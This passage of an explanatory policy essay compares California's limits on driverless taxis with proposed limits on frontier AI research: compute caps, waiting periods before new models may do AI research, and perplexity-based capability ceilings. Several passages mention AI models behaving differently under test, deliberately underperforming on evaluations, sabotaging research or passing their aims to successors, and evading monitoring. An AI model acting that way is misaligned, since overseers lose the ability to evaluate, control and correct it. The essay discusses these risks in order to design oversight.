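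The CPUC later settled for the largest penalty it could impose, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. Claims Journal (2024) gives the total as $112,500. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, could easily pay that, but losing its permits shut down its whole driverless business in California for as long as the suspension lasted.

### Waymo and the limits of 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has kept expanding. According to CBS News, the DMV approved a much larger area for its cars in 2025, when Waymo was, by its own figures, giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. The CPUC gave its own approval on 14 August 2026, so Waymo can now extend its service to the rest of the Bay Area, to Sacramento and to all of Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, according to Maxwell's *Waymo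 Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026). Its commercial fleet has grown to nearly 4,000 cars, about 1,200 of them in the Bay Area, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026).

The newest restriction, on place, dates from 11 November, when the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Three of them had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" for construction workers, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones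 and emergency vehicles. Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

A ban on one type of road costs the operator much less than a suspension, which probably makes it easier for an agency to impose early. Waymo's cars in Los Angeles, more than 1,000 of them, kept running on surface streets after the freeway ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo said the freeway incidents behind the ban had involved no injuries or collisions, whereas Cruise's suspension came after a serious injury.

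Waymo had already voluntarily stopped freeway rides in May after similar problems, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to address how their software handled closed ramps and construction zones. After it resumed freeway rides, its cars drove into construction zones again. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. Waymo now has to convince the DMV that its cars are ready to return, a decision it could make for itself in May.

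Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in every market where they had been using them, although the order applies only in California. This is the reverse of leakage, in which a limit in one place moves the activity to another. The same software drives the cars in Phoenix and Miami, so a fault found near Burlingame is a danger there too, and a crash would hurt the company everywhere. An AI laboratory under a limit on research would have less reason to act this way, because moving the work to another state wouldn't expose it to the same public blame.

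Waymo's record also shows that the number of machines matters even when each one is improving. The Los Angeles Times found that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more of them on the road. A regulator would loosen the limits after looking only at the rate, but tighten them after looking only at the total. Passengers deciding whether to get in care about the rate, while a fire department that has to work around stalled cars cares more about the total.

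New California DMV rules let local officials ban driverless cars from a zone while an emergency lasts. Cars already inside have to leave. The company has two minutes after the electronic request to move or divert its fleet, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Police can also now cite the company for its cars' traffic violations, which addresses the complaint the cities made in 2022. A company that ignores a zone risks having its permit restricted or suspended, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. From July 2028, a separate state law, SB 1246, will expose companies to fines if a car interferes with emergency services for more than 30 minutes.

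The same rules allowed tests of heavy driverless trucks on California's roads. Industry representatives point out that these trucks need no rest breaks and can run nearly 24 hours a day, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Human drivers have to rest because they get tired, so a limit on a machine's hours needs another reason, such as the quiet streets that justified Cruise's night permit or the time people need to check the machine's work.

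On 3 December the CPUC voted unanimously to widen public disclosure of where and when driverless taxis may run. Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and Volkswagen had opposed this, and Tesla argued that its operating areas were trade secrets, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). The CPUC required only a few high-level details, but even these help with enforcement, since residents can't report a car for being outside its permitted area unless they know the area. The decision also allows driverless pickups at airports if the airport consents, whereas San Francisco could not refuse driverless taxis on its own streets in 2023.

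### Why officials could enforce these limits

The DMV could act quickly because Cruise and Waymo needed its permission to operate. It can suspend a permit immediately when it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, and the company then has to satisfy the agency before it can operate again. If California had relied on fines alone, the cars could have kept driving during any legal dispute.

Cars are also easy to see and count. San Francisco compiled its list of 92 stalled cars from emergency calls, while companies were claiming that their operating data was confidential and the public could read only redacted versions. But even though the October crash happened at a busy junction, Cruise was still able to withhold the most important seconds of the video.

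A laboratory that runs agents in its own data centre is much harder to limit in this way, because people nearby won't see an agent go wrong and report it. The laboratory also doesn't need a permit like Cruise's. The European Union can restrict a model's access to its market, but that threat matters less if the company only uses the model internally.

Lawmakers who wanted a permit for AI agents could still borrow the structure of California's permits for driverless cars. Cruise's permit set separate conditions for hours, area, type of road, speed and weather, so officials could change one without changing the others. A permit for agents might limit the number of copies, the networks they can reach, the kinds of task they do and how long they can work without review. After an incident like OpenAI's in July, a regulator could withdraw access to outside networks and let the rest of the work continue,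 much as the DMV barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on streets.

### Interruptions to the power supply

Grid operators can limit a data centre's running time through curtailment, which means requiring or paying it to use less electricity when supplies are short. Curtailment is enforceable for the same reasons the taxi limits were: the site depends on its grid connection, the limit is set in megawatts, and the meter shows within the hour whether the site complied.

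Curtailment is usually a small percentage of the year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that shuts down completely for 0.25% of the year is off for about 22 hours. At 1%, it is off for about 88 hours, or a little over three and a half days. If the percentage refers to energy instead, a site that cuts its annual electricity use by 1% by running at half power runs that way for about 175 hours.

Interruptions on this scale help the grid a great deal because they come when demand is highest, but they do almost nothing to slow AI research. Epoch AI estimates that global AI capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate an operator would make up a 1% loss in about three days. The chips may not even stop, since a site with its own generators can switch to those. A grid rule could slow research only by imposing far longer interruptions, most of which the grid would not need.

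A moratorium on new data centres leaves existing sites running, so it has little effect at first, but the effect grows over time. If a one-year halt stopped all growth in capacity everywhere, the world would end the year with about 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had. No state or country can do that alone, and companies could still put newer chips into their existing buildings.

Rules that require a chatbot to remind its user to take a break after several hours protect people who may be spending too long with it. They don't reduce how long the system runs, because its chips can start on someone else's request as soon as the conversation ends.

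## Capping the computing used to build more capable AI

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen proposed a limit that would slow AI research, unlike limits on driverless taxis and on data centres' power use, which have little effect on it. Each AI company would keep its capabilities research below a fixed share of its compute and use the rest to serve customers and do safety work. It would publish its compute figures regularly, and an independent auditor would check them.

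A simpler rule would delay only large training runs, which account for a small part of the compute that goes into a new model. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay on the design of slowdowns, puts final training runs at about 10% of research compute, though this comes mainly from an estimate for one laboratory in one year. Much of the rest goes into experiments, where companies find better algorithms. Lifland argues that if a rule delays only the training runs, companies will accumulate unused improvements. Progress could then jump when the next run starts, and someone could steal the improvements in the meantime.

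In its latest delay, Anthropic put off the first phase of training its next flagship model from November to January and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the delay.

### How the proposal divides compute

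Dean and Larsen use hypothetical figures to show what a company might disclose and how it could reallocate its compute.

| Use of compute | What it includes | Example | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Training more capable models, experiments on algorithms and data, making training data, and AI agents that help with any of these | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | Answering requests that come through apps, websites and customers' own software | 19% | 51% |
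| Customer traffic used for training | Requests whose contents the company later feeds into a new model | 2% | about 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | Research with minimal effect on capabilities, including much safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use | 7% | 7% |

Research counts as capabilities research, and falls under the cap, unless it qualifies as having minimal effect on capabilities. The company also has to classify its internal inference, which is everything its staff and agents run on finished or half-finished models. A test for dangerous behaviour may count as safety work, while a coding agent that improves the training software counts as capabilities research. Most of the practice attempts a model makes in reinforcement learning, which trains it by rewarding it for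 completing tasks, also count as capabilities research.

Dean and Larsen give capabilities totals of 66% before the reallocation and 20% after it because they include customer traffic that the company trains on. The other active uses each grow about 2.7 times, so the freed compute is divided among them in proportion to their earlier shares. A cap alone wouldn't guarantee this division, since the company could use all of the freed compute to serve customers without increasing the compute used for safety.

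### How much time a cap would buy

Suppose a company has one million H100-equivalents. That is a realistic size for a leading laboratory, since ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* compares about 1.2 million H100s to Anthropic's compute. Running all day, the chips supply 24 million chip-hours a day. Capabilities research gets 15.4 million of those chip-hours if its share is 64%, 4.6 million if it is 19%, and 3.6 million if it is 15%.

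Dean and Larsen's rough main estimate is that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of ever faster recursive self-improvement, by a year.

The delay is only about a year, even though the company gives up more than three quarters of its research compute, because its fleet keeps growing. If the fleet grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for global capacity, 15% of it would supply 15.4 million chip-hours a day after about 15 months. Research under the cap would therefore run about 15 months behind research without it. Capabilities would fall behind by less at first, because the company keeps its existing models and algorithms. This calculation is much cruder than a full forecast but gives a delay of similar size. If the fleet grew only 2.5-fold a year, the lag would be about 19 months.

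The estimate also assumes that companies keep to the cap and classify their work honestly, and it depends on how soon an explosion would otherwise come, which forecasters disagree widely about. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August and the cap proposal later. Its members' median dates for the full automation of software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. A cap that starts in January 2027 would arrive just in time under the earliest forecast and years ahead under the latest.

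*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI systems can complete. The evidence includes two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which task length rose steadily with training compute when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. A cap on the share of compute used for research cuts research compute once, then lets it grow as fast as before. If the paper's model is right, such a cap would delay progress by a fixed period but wouldn't slow it after that.

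Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI systems from taking control from people, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. The main drawback they would have to justify abroad is a smaller lead over China, although ChinaTalk doubts that restrictions of this kind would eliminate the lead.

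### A share of the fleet or a fixed amount

If the company in the example doubles its fleet to two million H100-equivalents, it has 48 million chip-hours a day. A 15% cap then allows 7.2 million for capabilities research, twice as much as before. An absolute cap keeps the limit at 3.6 million, which is 7.5% of the larger fleet's daily chip-hours.

Capping research's share of a company's computing gives the company a reason to add capacity. With a 15% cap, each extra chip-hour of research requires nearly six extra chip-hours of other work, which brings in money for more chips if it serves paying customers. A company could also enlarge the total without adding any useful work, for example by buying a business that only serves customers or by installing chips it leaves idle. If idle chips count towards the total, 100,000 of them would raise the research allowance by 360,000 chip-hours a day.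 The rule should calculate the share only from chips that are demonstrably in use for something other than relabelled research.

Absolute caps have different problems. A company could split in two and claim an allowance for each half, so the regulator would have to treat related firms as one. Splitting gains nothing under a cap on the share, because 15% of each half adds up to 15% of the whole. An absolute allowance that is the same for every company also restricts only the largest ones, so smaller rivals can catch up. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that this makes some risks worse, since more companies end up with dangerous capabilities.

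That essay nevertheless favors an absolute cap on each company's yearly research compute. A tax below the cap would rise steeply as a company approached it, but small companies would pay nothing. A separate limit would apply to single training runs, so that a company couldn't put its whole research allowance into one enormous model. A company could do this even at 15%. If, for illustration, each H100-equivalent completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 3.6 million chip-hours a day would reach California's 10^26 threshold in about three weeks. A limit on single runs also helps to catch cheating, because a huge training run is harder to pass off as customer service than thousands of small experiments.

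A fixed absolute cap becomes harder to enforce over time. As chips and algorithms improve, the gap widens between what a company does and what it could do by breaking the rule. This increases the temptation to cheat, and more companies become able to reach the forbidden level. The essay therefore suggests letting the cap rise slowly, at a rate officials can adjust. A cap on the share of computing also lets the permitted amount rise, but at whatever rate companies buy chips.

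Algorithmic progress loosens both designs, as it does any compute cap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates this progress at about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed 3.6 million chip-hours could do as much after a year as about 12.6 million can today. A 15% share of a fleet that also grew 3.3-fold could do nearly twelve times as much as at the start. The actual increases would be smaller, because a cap on experiments should slow the discovery of better algorithms. Still, a drafter who wants the limit to last more than a few months would do better to set both a share and an absolute ceiling, and apply whichever is lower.

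### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August the AI Futures Project suggested setting minimums for permitted uses of compute instead of directly capping capabilities research. A company would spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it makes public, or donate that second share to safety non-profits. This would leave at most 5% for capabilities research.

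In the million-chip example, customers would get 16.8 million chip-hours a day, safety research 6 million and capabilities research 1.2 million. The modelling behind the proposal assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as putting another 5% of the company's compute into capabilities research. That makes the effective total for capabilities 2.4 million chip-hours a day, a third less than under the 15% cap. The modelling assumes that the minimums begin only when AI can fully automate software engineering, so its results aren't directly comparable to the one-year delay that Dean and Larsen estimate from January 2027.

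The minimums would force much larger changes in how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen's example company would have to increase its service to customers almost fourfold and its safety research about sixfold. If all companies did this at once, they would probably have to cut prices to attract enough customers. A company with too few customers would have to turn off some research chips to maintain the required proportions. Companies may also lack enough good safety projects, at least at first.

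The AI Futures Project accepts that its minimum share of computing for safety research needs a trial. It suggests starting at about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies used it all on capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the arrangement produces real safety research. It also describes reserving 100% of computing for customers, which would amount to a pause in building more capable models. This would be a stopgap, because a company could stockpile training data beforehand and its engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

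Capping this computing at a constant percentage gains most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the dangers are greater and AI can do more of the safety research. It thinks a well-run system based on assessing each company's risk would do better, because it would slow down only the companies with unsafe models. But a percentage is harder to abuse. It applies to every company alike, so an official can't punish one of them by overstating its risk.

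### Waiting for a risk threshold

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes that the government prepare now to redirect AI companies' compute and staff, but begin only if the danger becomes clearer. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company passed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers, building new applications, making AI models safer, or making society better able to withstand them.

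Even then, capabilities might improve much faster than they do today. The institute mainly wants to avoid large weekly or daily jumps, which would come too fast for anyone to prepare for. It doesn't propose a percentage.

The trigger in the institute's plan is fairly weak, because passing a threshold would only lead officials to consider a reallocation, according to the summary by Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would write guidelines in advance on how to move researchers and compute while keeping companies commercially viable. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, particularly if the government regulates badly.

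Waiting makes sense if AI turns out to speed up research only a little. In August the evidence was mixed. The institute noted that Anthropic's own tests suggested its models' capabilities were growing faster than before, but Epoch AI's independent tests didn't yet show this acceleration. A threshold also makes agreement easier, since people who doubt that AI can automate research can accept a rule they don't expect to ever take effect.

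Officials may recognise the threshold too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has automated software engineering, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. In August the project's members disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin at once, but by November Lifland wanted companies to start pacing as soon as possible. He gives the example of a 10% cap throughout the period of rapid progress, which would not depend on a trigger.

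A conditional cap could take effect quickly only if companies already kept the records of computing use that any compute limit requires. The case for starting those records now is therefore stronger than the case for capping compute at any particular percentage.

### Work that is hard to classify

Some safety research also makes models more capable. In April, for instance, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. A good method would help people control advanced AI, but it would also get better work out of the stronger model. Under Dean and Larsen's strict rule for mixed work, this project would have to compete with the next commercial model for the same 3.6 million chip-hours, and a company under market pressure might well put the commercial model first.

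Dean and Larsen's definitions also overlap, since non-capabilities research may have "minimal" effects on capabilities, but "any" effect is enough to bring research under the cap. An auditor would have to decide which definition applies to research with a minimal effect. They accept that many cases will be unclear, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with exempt compute.

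The AI Futures Project would avoid the argument by making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But if companies had to publish everything, they might protect their secrets by doing their safety research on old code, and the findings might not apply to the models they use. Auditors could therefore approve some redactions, for example to hide a model's design.

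A drafter could combine the approaches by counting mixed research under the cap unless the company publishes it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests a further incentive, a higher cap for companies that make an approved case that they can safely manage faster progress, so that safety research would increase a company's compute allowance instead of using it up.

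Customer conversations are hard to classify because their purpose can change after the computing is done. Suppose an agent spends an afternoon in January fixing a customer's software. The company records this as customer service, but in June it adds the record of the agent's work to the training data for a new model. The work has now contributed to capabilities research, months after the company published its January figures. The rule would have to require the company either to correct those figures or to count the hours against its June allowance.

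This loophole grows as companies serve more customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company trains on roughly a tenth of its customer traffic before the reallocation but only about a fiftieth afterwards. If it kept using a tenth, that traffic alone would take up about 5% of its compute, equal to a third of a 15% allowance. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from training on customer data or any other data they retain from serving customers. A ban is easier to check than a percentage, but it would stop companies from using conversations to correct mistakes customers report.

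Moving research to a contractor is even more worrying, because the work can disappear from the company's accounts altogether. If a contractor does a million chip-hours of research a day for the company in the example, the true total rises from 3.6 million to 4.6 million, 28% above the cap. Dean and Larsen list outside compute and misclassified research among the loopholes they worry about most, partly because companies can drift into them without deliberately lying. They want each company to state explicitly that it isn't using either.

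The contractor might use the company's own models. It could pay for access like any other customer, have a model solve thousands of programming problems, grade the answers and sell them back to the company as training data. The company would record the inference as customer service, so work that advanced its research would also help it meet a 70% minimum. The AI Futures Project would prevent this by banning companies from buying AI-generated data. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* has a broader test, which counts any compute or paid access to AI models that the company controls and whose output benefits its research. That would cover a contractor working to the company's orders, but probably not an independent firm that made a dataset on its own initiative and offered it to everyone.

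### The cost of delayed benefits

The main objection to a cap is that it would delay any benefits of more capable AI. The Institute for Progress lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the benefits that people could lose in a slowdown. If a model that would have found a treatment arrives a year late, people who needed the treatment that year go without it.

Supporters reply that a cap on research leaves companies free to serve customers. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* notes that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. Semafor's *View* argues that current capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. Under Dean and Larsen's reallocation, compute for customers in the million-chip example would rise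 from 4.6 million to 12.2 million chip-hours a day. A ban on new data centres, by contrast, would restrict both customers and researchers.

The reply is convincing for benefits that depend on more people using today's models, but not for benefits that depend on solving problems those models can't solve, however many copies a company runs. Nobody knows how much of the expected benefit falls into each group, and both sides tend to assume the split that supports their argument.

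Prices for customers might also fall more slowly under a cap. Experiments that make models cheaper to run improve algorithms, so they would probably count as capabilities research. Regulators could exempt those experiments, but a company could then use the same efficiency gains to fit more research into its allowance.

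## Waiting periods and capability ceilings for use inside AI companies

A cap on research compute still lets a company use its newest model for its remaining research. On 30 November 2026, in his second essay on pacing, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would restrict the model instead. Under this law, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models for a period after its training. He suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

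The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a passage in which Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end is what companies have done for years, such as using AI to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other is full recursive self-improvement, which no human would take part in or understand, and which Amodei thinks no company should attempt.

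The waiting period sets a limit between these extremes based on a model's age. Officials still have to recognise when a new model is doing capabilities research, but they don't have to rank research tasks by danger, because a model that is old enough may do any of them.

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in legislation for companies at or near the frontier. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News sets them out:

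1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they approve, test and audit the models. Officials can block release, internal use or training if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
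4. A waiting period prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. Officials can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without safety and security measures to match.

The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the compute used for capabilities research. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a compute limit only slows it down.

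### Anthropic's 14-day trial

Anthropic has adopted a short waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step, and he said the period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times.

The trial exempts safety and security research. Mynavi News reports that staff can use a model for such research as soon as Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Meanwhile, human researchers have time to study the new model's characteristics. They might check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, a problem that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects to get worse. If they found a serious fault on the tenth day, the model would not yet have written any of its successor's training code.

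A fixed wait ends on the same day whether or not the researchers have finished. Under Amodei's proposed law the agency could extend it, but in the trial Anthropic decides whether to extend it, which models advance the frontier, and which research counts as safety work. The exemption for safety work matters because some safety research, such as Anthropic's April experiment on supervising stronger models, also makes models more capable.

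### How far a wait slows the cycle

Suppose a company takes T days to build one generation of models and must then wait w days before that generation can help with the next. If no work on the next generation happens during the wait, the full cycle lasts T + w days, and the number of generations in a year is

365 / (T + w)

This can't exceed 365/w, however fast the AI becomes. The table compares a company that needs 120 days for a generation with one that needs 10. Both values of T are illustrative.

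| Wait | Most generations possible in a year | Generations a year if T = 120 | Generations a year if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 3.0 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 26 | 2.7 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 6 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 4 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

A 14-day wait makes the slower company's cycle only 12% longer, but it makes the faster company's cycle 2.4 times as long. With a 90-day wait, the slower cycle is 75% longer and the faster one is ten times as long. The wait therefore slows research only a little while people still set the pace, but it becomes a severe restriction if AI sets the pace instead. It also doesn't require anyone to announce that the dangerous period has begun, which is an advantage over rules that take effect only when officials recognise a threshold.

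The actual slowdown would be smaller, because older models and human researchers keep working during the wait. Suppose the previous model does research half as fast as the new one. If T is 120 days and the wait is 60, the previous model would do 30 days' worth of the new model's work during the wait, and the cycle would last 150 days instead of 180.

If T is 10 days, the older model could build the successor on its own in 20 days, long before the new model's 60-day wait ended. The company could therefore train new models more often than the table allows. But it still couldn't use any model for research until that model was 60 days old, so a chain in which each model helps build the next would have at most about six links a year.

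How much a company loses by relying on the older model depends on how quickly models are improving. Suppose the length of task that the best Claude model can complete kept growing at its average rate over the two years to March 2026. The longest tasks a model could complete would then be about 10% shorter than the newest model's if it were 14 days behind, about a third shorter at 60 days, and nearly 50% shorter at 90 days. Capability jumps when a new model is released, so the actual gap would vary, but at the recent pace a 14-day wait would barely weaken the AI that does the research.

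Amodei's legal wait covers models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could also avoid it by releasing a series of upgrades that are each too small to qualify. Ten improvements of 5% compound to 63%. To prevent this, the law could compare each model with the last one that went through the full wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

The end of training is just as hard to define. Engineers keep adjusting a model after the long first phase, so a company could use a nearly finished version for research before the waiting period began. A careful drafter would apply the waiting period to every version a training run produces, including unfinished ones.

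### Pachocki's limit on prediction

A capability ceiling restricts models by what they can do instead of by their age. Pachocki's proposal of 22 November would stop companies from developing models beyond an agreed level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base the level partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't trained on.

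For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the second and so on through N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

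OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models have since fallen below 0.8. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its models went from a perplexity of about 2.7 to less than 2.3. The models below 0.8 showed what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, even though the numerical change looks small. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions came one after another. He expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and he says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

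The best argument for his limit is that a test of hacking ability can't reveal a skill nobody thought to look for, whereas a general measure may show that something is about to change. Unlike a compute cap, the limit would also hold steady as algorithms improve, because it applies to the resulting model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a METR employee made a similar point when Pachocki's post came out, and that Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for limits.

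However, perplexity measures only pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score although almost three years separate them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason at length before they answer. A limit set just below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and so wants to use other measurements too.

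Comparing companies' scores is difficult because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum before dividing by N) of 800. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,250, its log-perplexity is 0.64. The engineer Andrew O'Shei raises this problem in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026). Microsoft's AI chief also says the companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An auditor could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

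Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI probably wouldn't want to give that code to rivals, and if it published the code, rivals would soon train their models on it. An independent body would probably have to write or collect a text and keep it secret.

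This limit would give companies a reason to make their models look worse on the test, whereas cheating is usually meant to make them look better. A company could use larger tokens, which raise the score and so make the model look weaker. It could leave out of pretraining the kind of text the test contains, then teach the model that material later. It could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the remaining compute to train reasoning instead. An auditor would therefore also have to test what the finished model can do.

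O'Shei would rely only on tests of dangerous skills, run in isolated environments, because perplexity can't predict what an agent will do once it has access to other software. Pachocki answers that tests of particular skills go out of date within a few years, as those for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had by the time of GPT-4. Both are right, and a regulator would do well to use perplexity as an early warning and tests of dangerous skills to decide whether a model may be used.

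Perplexity also has an unknown lower bound, since no model could predict every token with certainty. In Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki himself lists as a drawback that smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability as models approach that bound. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability, so the intervals should shrink as perplexity falls.

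The proposal's largest gap is that it doesn't fully specify what a company must do before exceeding the limit. Pachocki suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before answering. He doesn't say how well the successor must work or who would check it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out. Without those details, companies could agree on the limit and then each declare that it had met the condition.

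Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took the idea further on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Its first criterion for passing a threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman would relax the limits as confidence in safety measures and people's own capabilities grew. Unlike Amodei, Altman and Brockman give the government no role in enforcing the limits, Parekh notes.

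### Keeping the newest models out of research

A proposal published in August by the AI Futures Project would let companies build more capable models, but only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. A series of models in which each helps to build the next could then grow by little more than one model a year. The wait resembles Amodei's but is three to four and a half times as long, and it applies to every model, however small the improvement.

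The AI Futures Project gives several reasons to favour an age rule. The rule would delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Companies would probably release a model to the public before they could use it in their own research, so outsiders would have time to find its faults and adapt to it. Compared with the project's minimum compute shares, the rule would slow progress more at high levels of capability and less at low levels. People who doubt that AI research will speed up suddenly can accept the rule, because it would do little harm if they are right.

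A training date is easier to check than a capability score, but a company could substantially retrain a model and keep its old date. If every change restarted the nine-month waiting period, companies would be reluctant to fix security faults in the models their researchers use, so the rule would have to allow small, documented repairs. A company could also make an old model more useful without changing its training date, by giving it better tools or more compute for each task.

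The AI Futures Project's more complicated alternative would bar models from AI research if they scored above a set level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A company might respond by training a model to do badly on tests of AI research. Auditors could train a copy of the model on research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerged. They could also have AI systems search the company's research for signs that staff had taught the model to underperform. The project thinks these methods would probably catch the deception. It also thinks a fixed ceiling would work within one country only if it were fairly high.

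Both versions require auditors to judge whether a model's work counts as AI research, which the project thinks is feasible with some practice. The project would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. The rule could instead allow safety research only within the compute set aside for published work.

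### Whether a wait is enough

Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is almost worthless. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, the company could no longer stop AI. Six waits would delay that point by 84 days, and he considers even this generous, since it assumes six generations and no progress during the waits. By the same calculation, the legally required wait that Amodei proposes would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. In his view, a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay or stop regardless of what competitors do.

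Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, also says that the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table supports his view for the 14-day trial. If T fell from 120 days to 10, a company could go from about three generations a year with no wait to 15 with the 14-day trial. With a 90-day wait, it would reach just under four. But each generation might then be a larger step than before. Amodei's fifth principle is meant for that case, since it would let officials stop a model that had outgrown its safeguards.

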